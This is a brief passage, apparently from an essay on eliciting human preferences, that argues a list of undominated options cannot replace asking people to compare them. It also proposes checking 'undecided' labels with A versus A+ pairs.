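It is also not enough to list the options that nothing else beats on every objective and leave the final choice open. Wang points out that such a list cannot distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. It can even include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, though people clearly prefer the first. Someone still has to ask people how they compare the listed options.

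The most serious objection to "undecided" labels is that people may use them to avoid thinking. Flanigan and Si offer no data on this, but some participants in the headset experiments postponed choosing even when there was only one headset. Developers could check for this by including pairs such as A and A+, where A+ is the same answer with a clear improvement. If someone labels many of these pairs "undecided", her other "undecided" labels are probably poor evidence of conflict.
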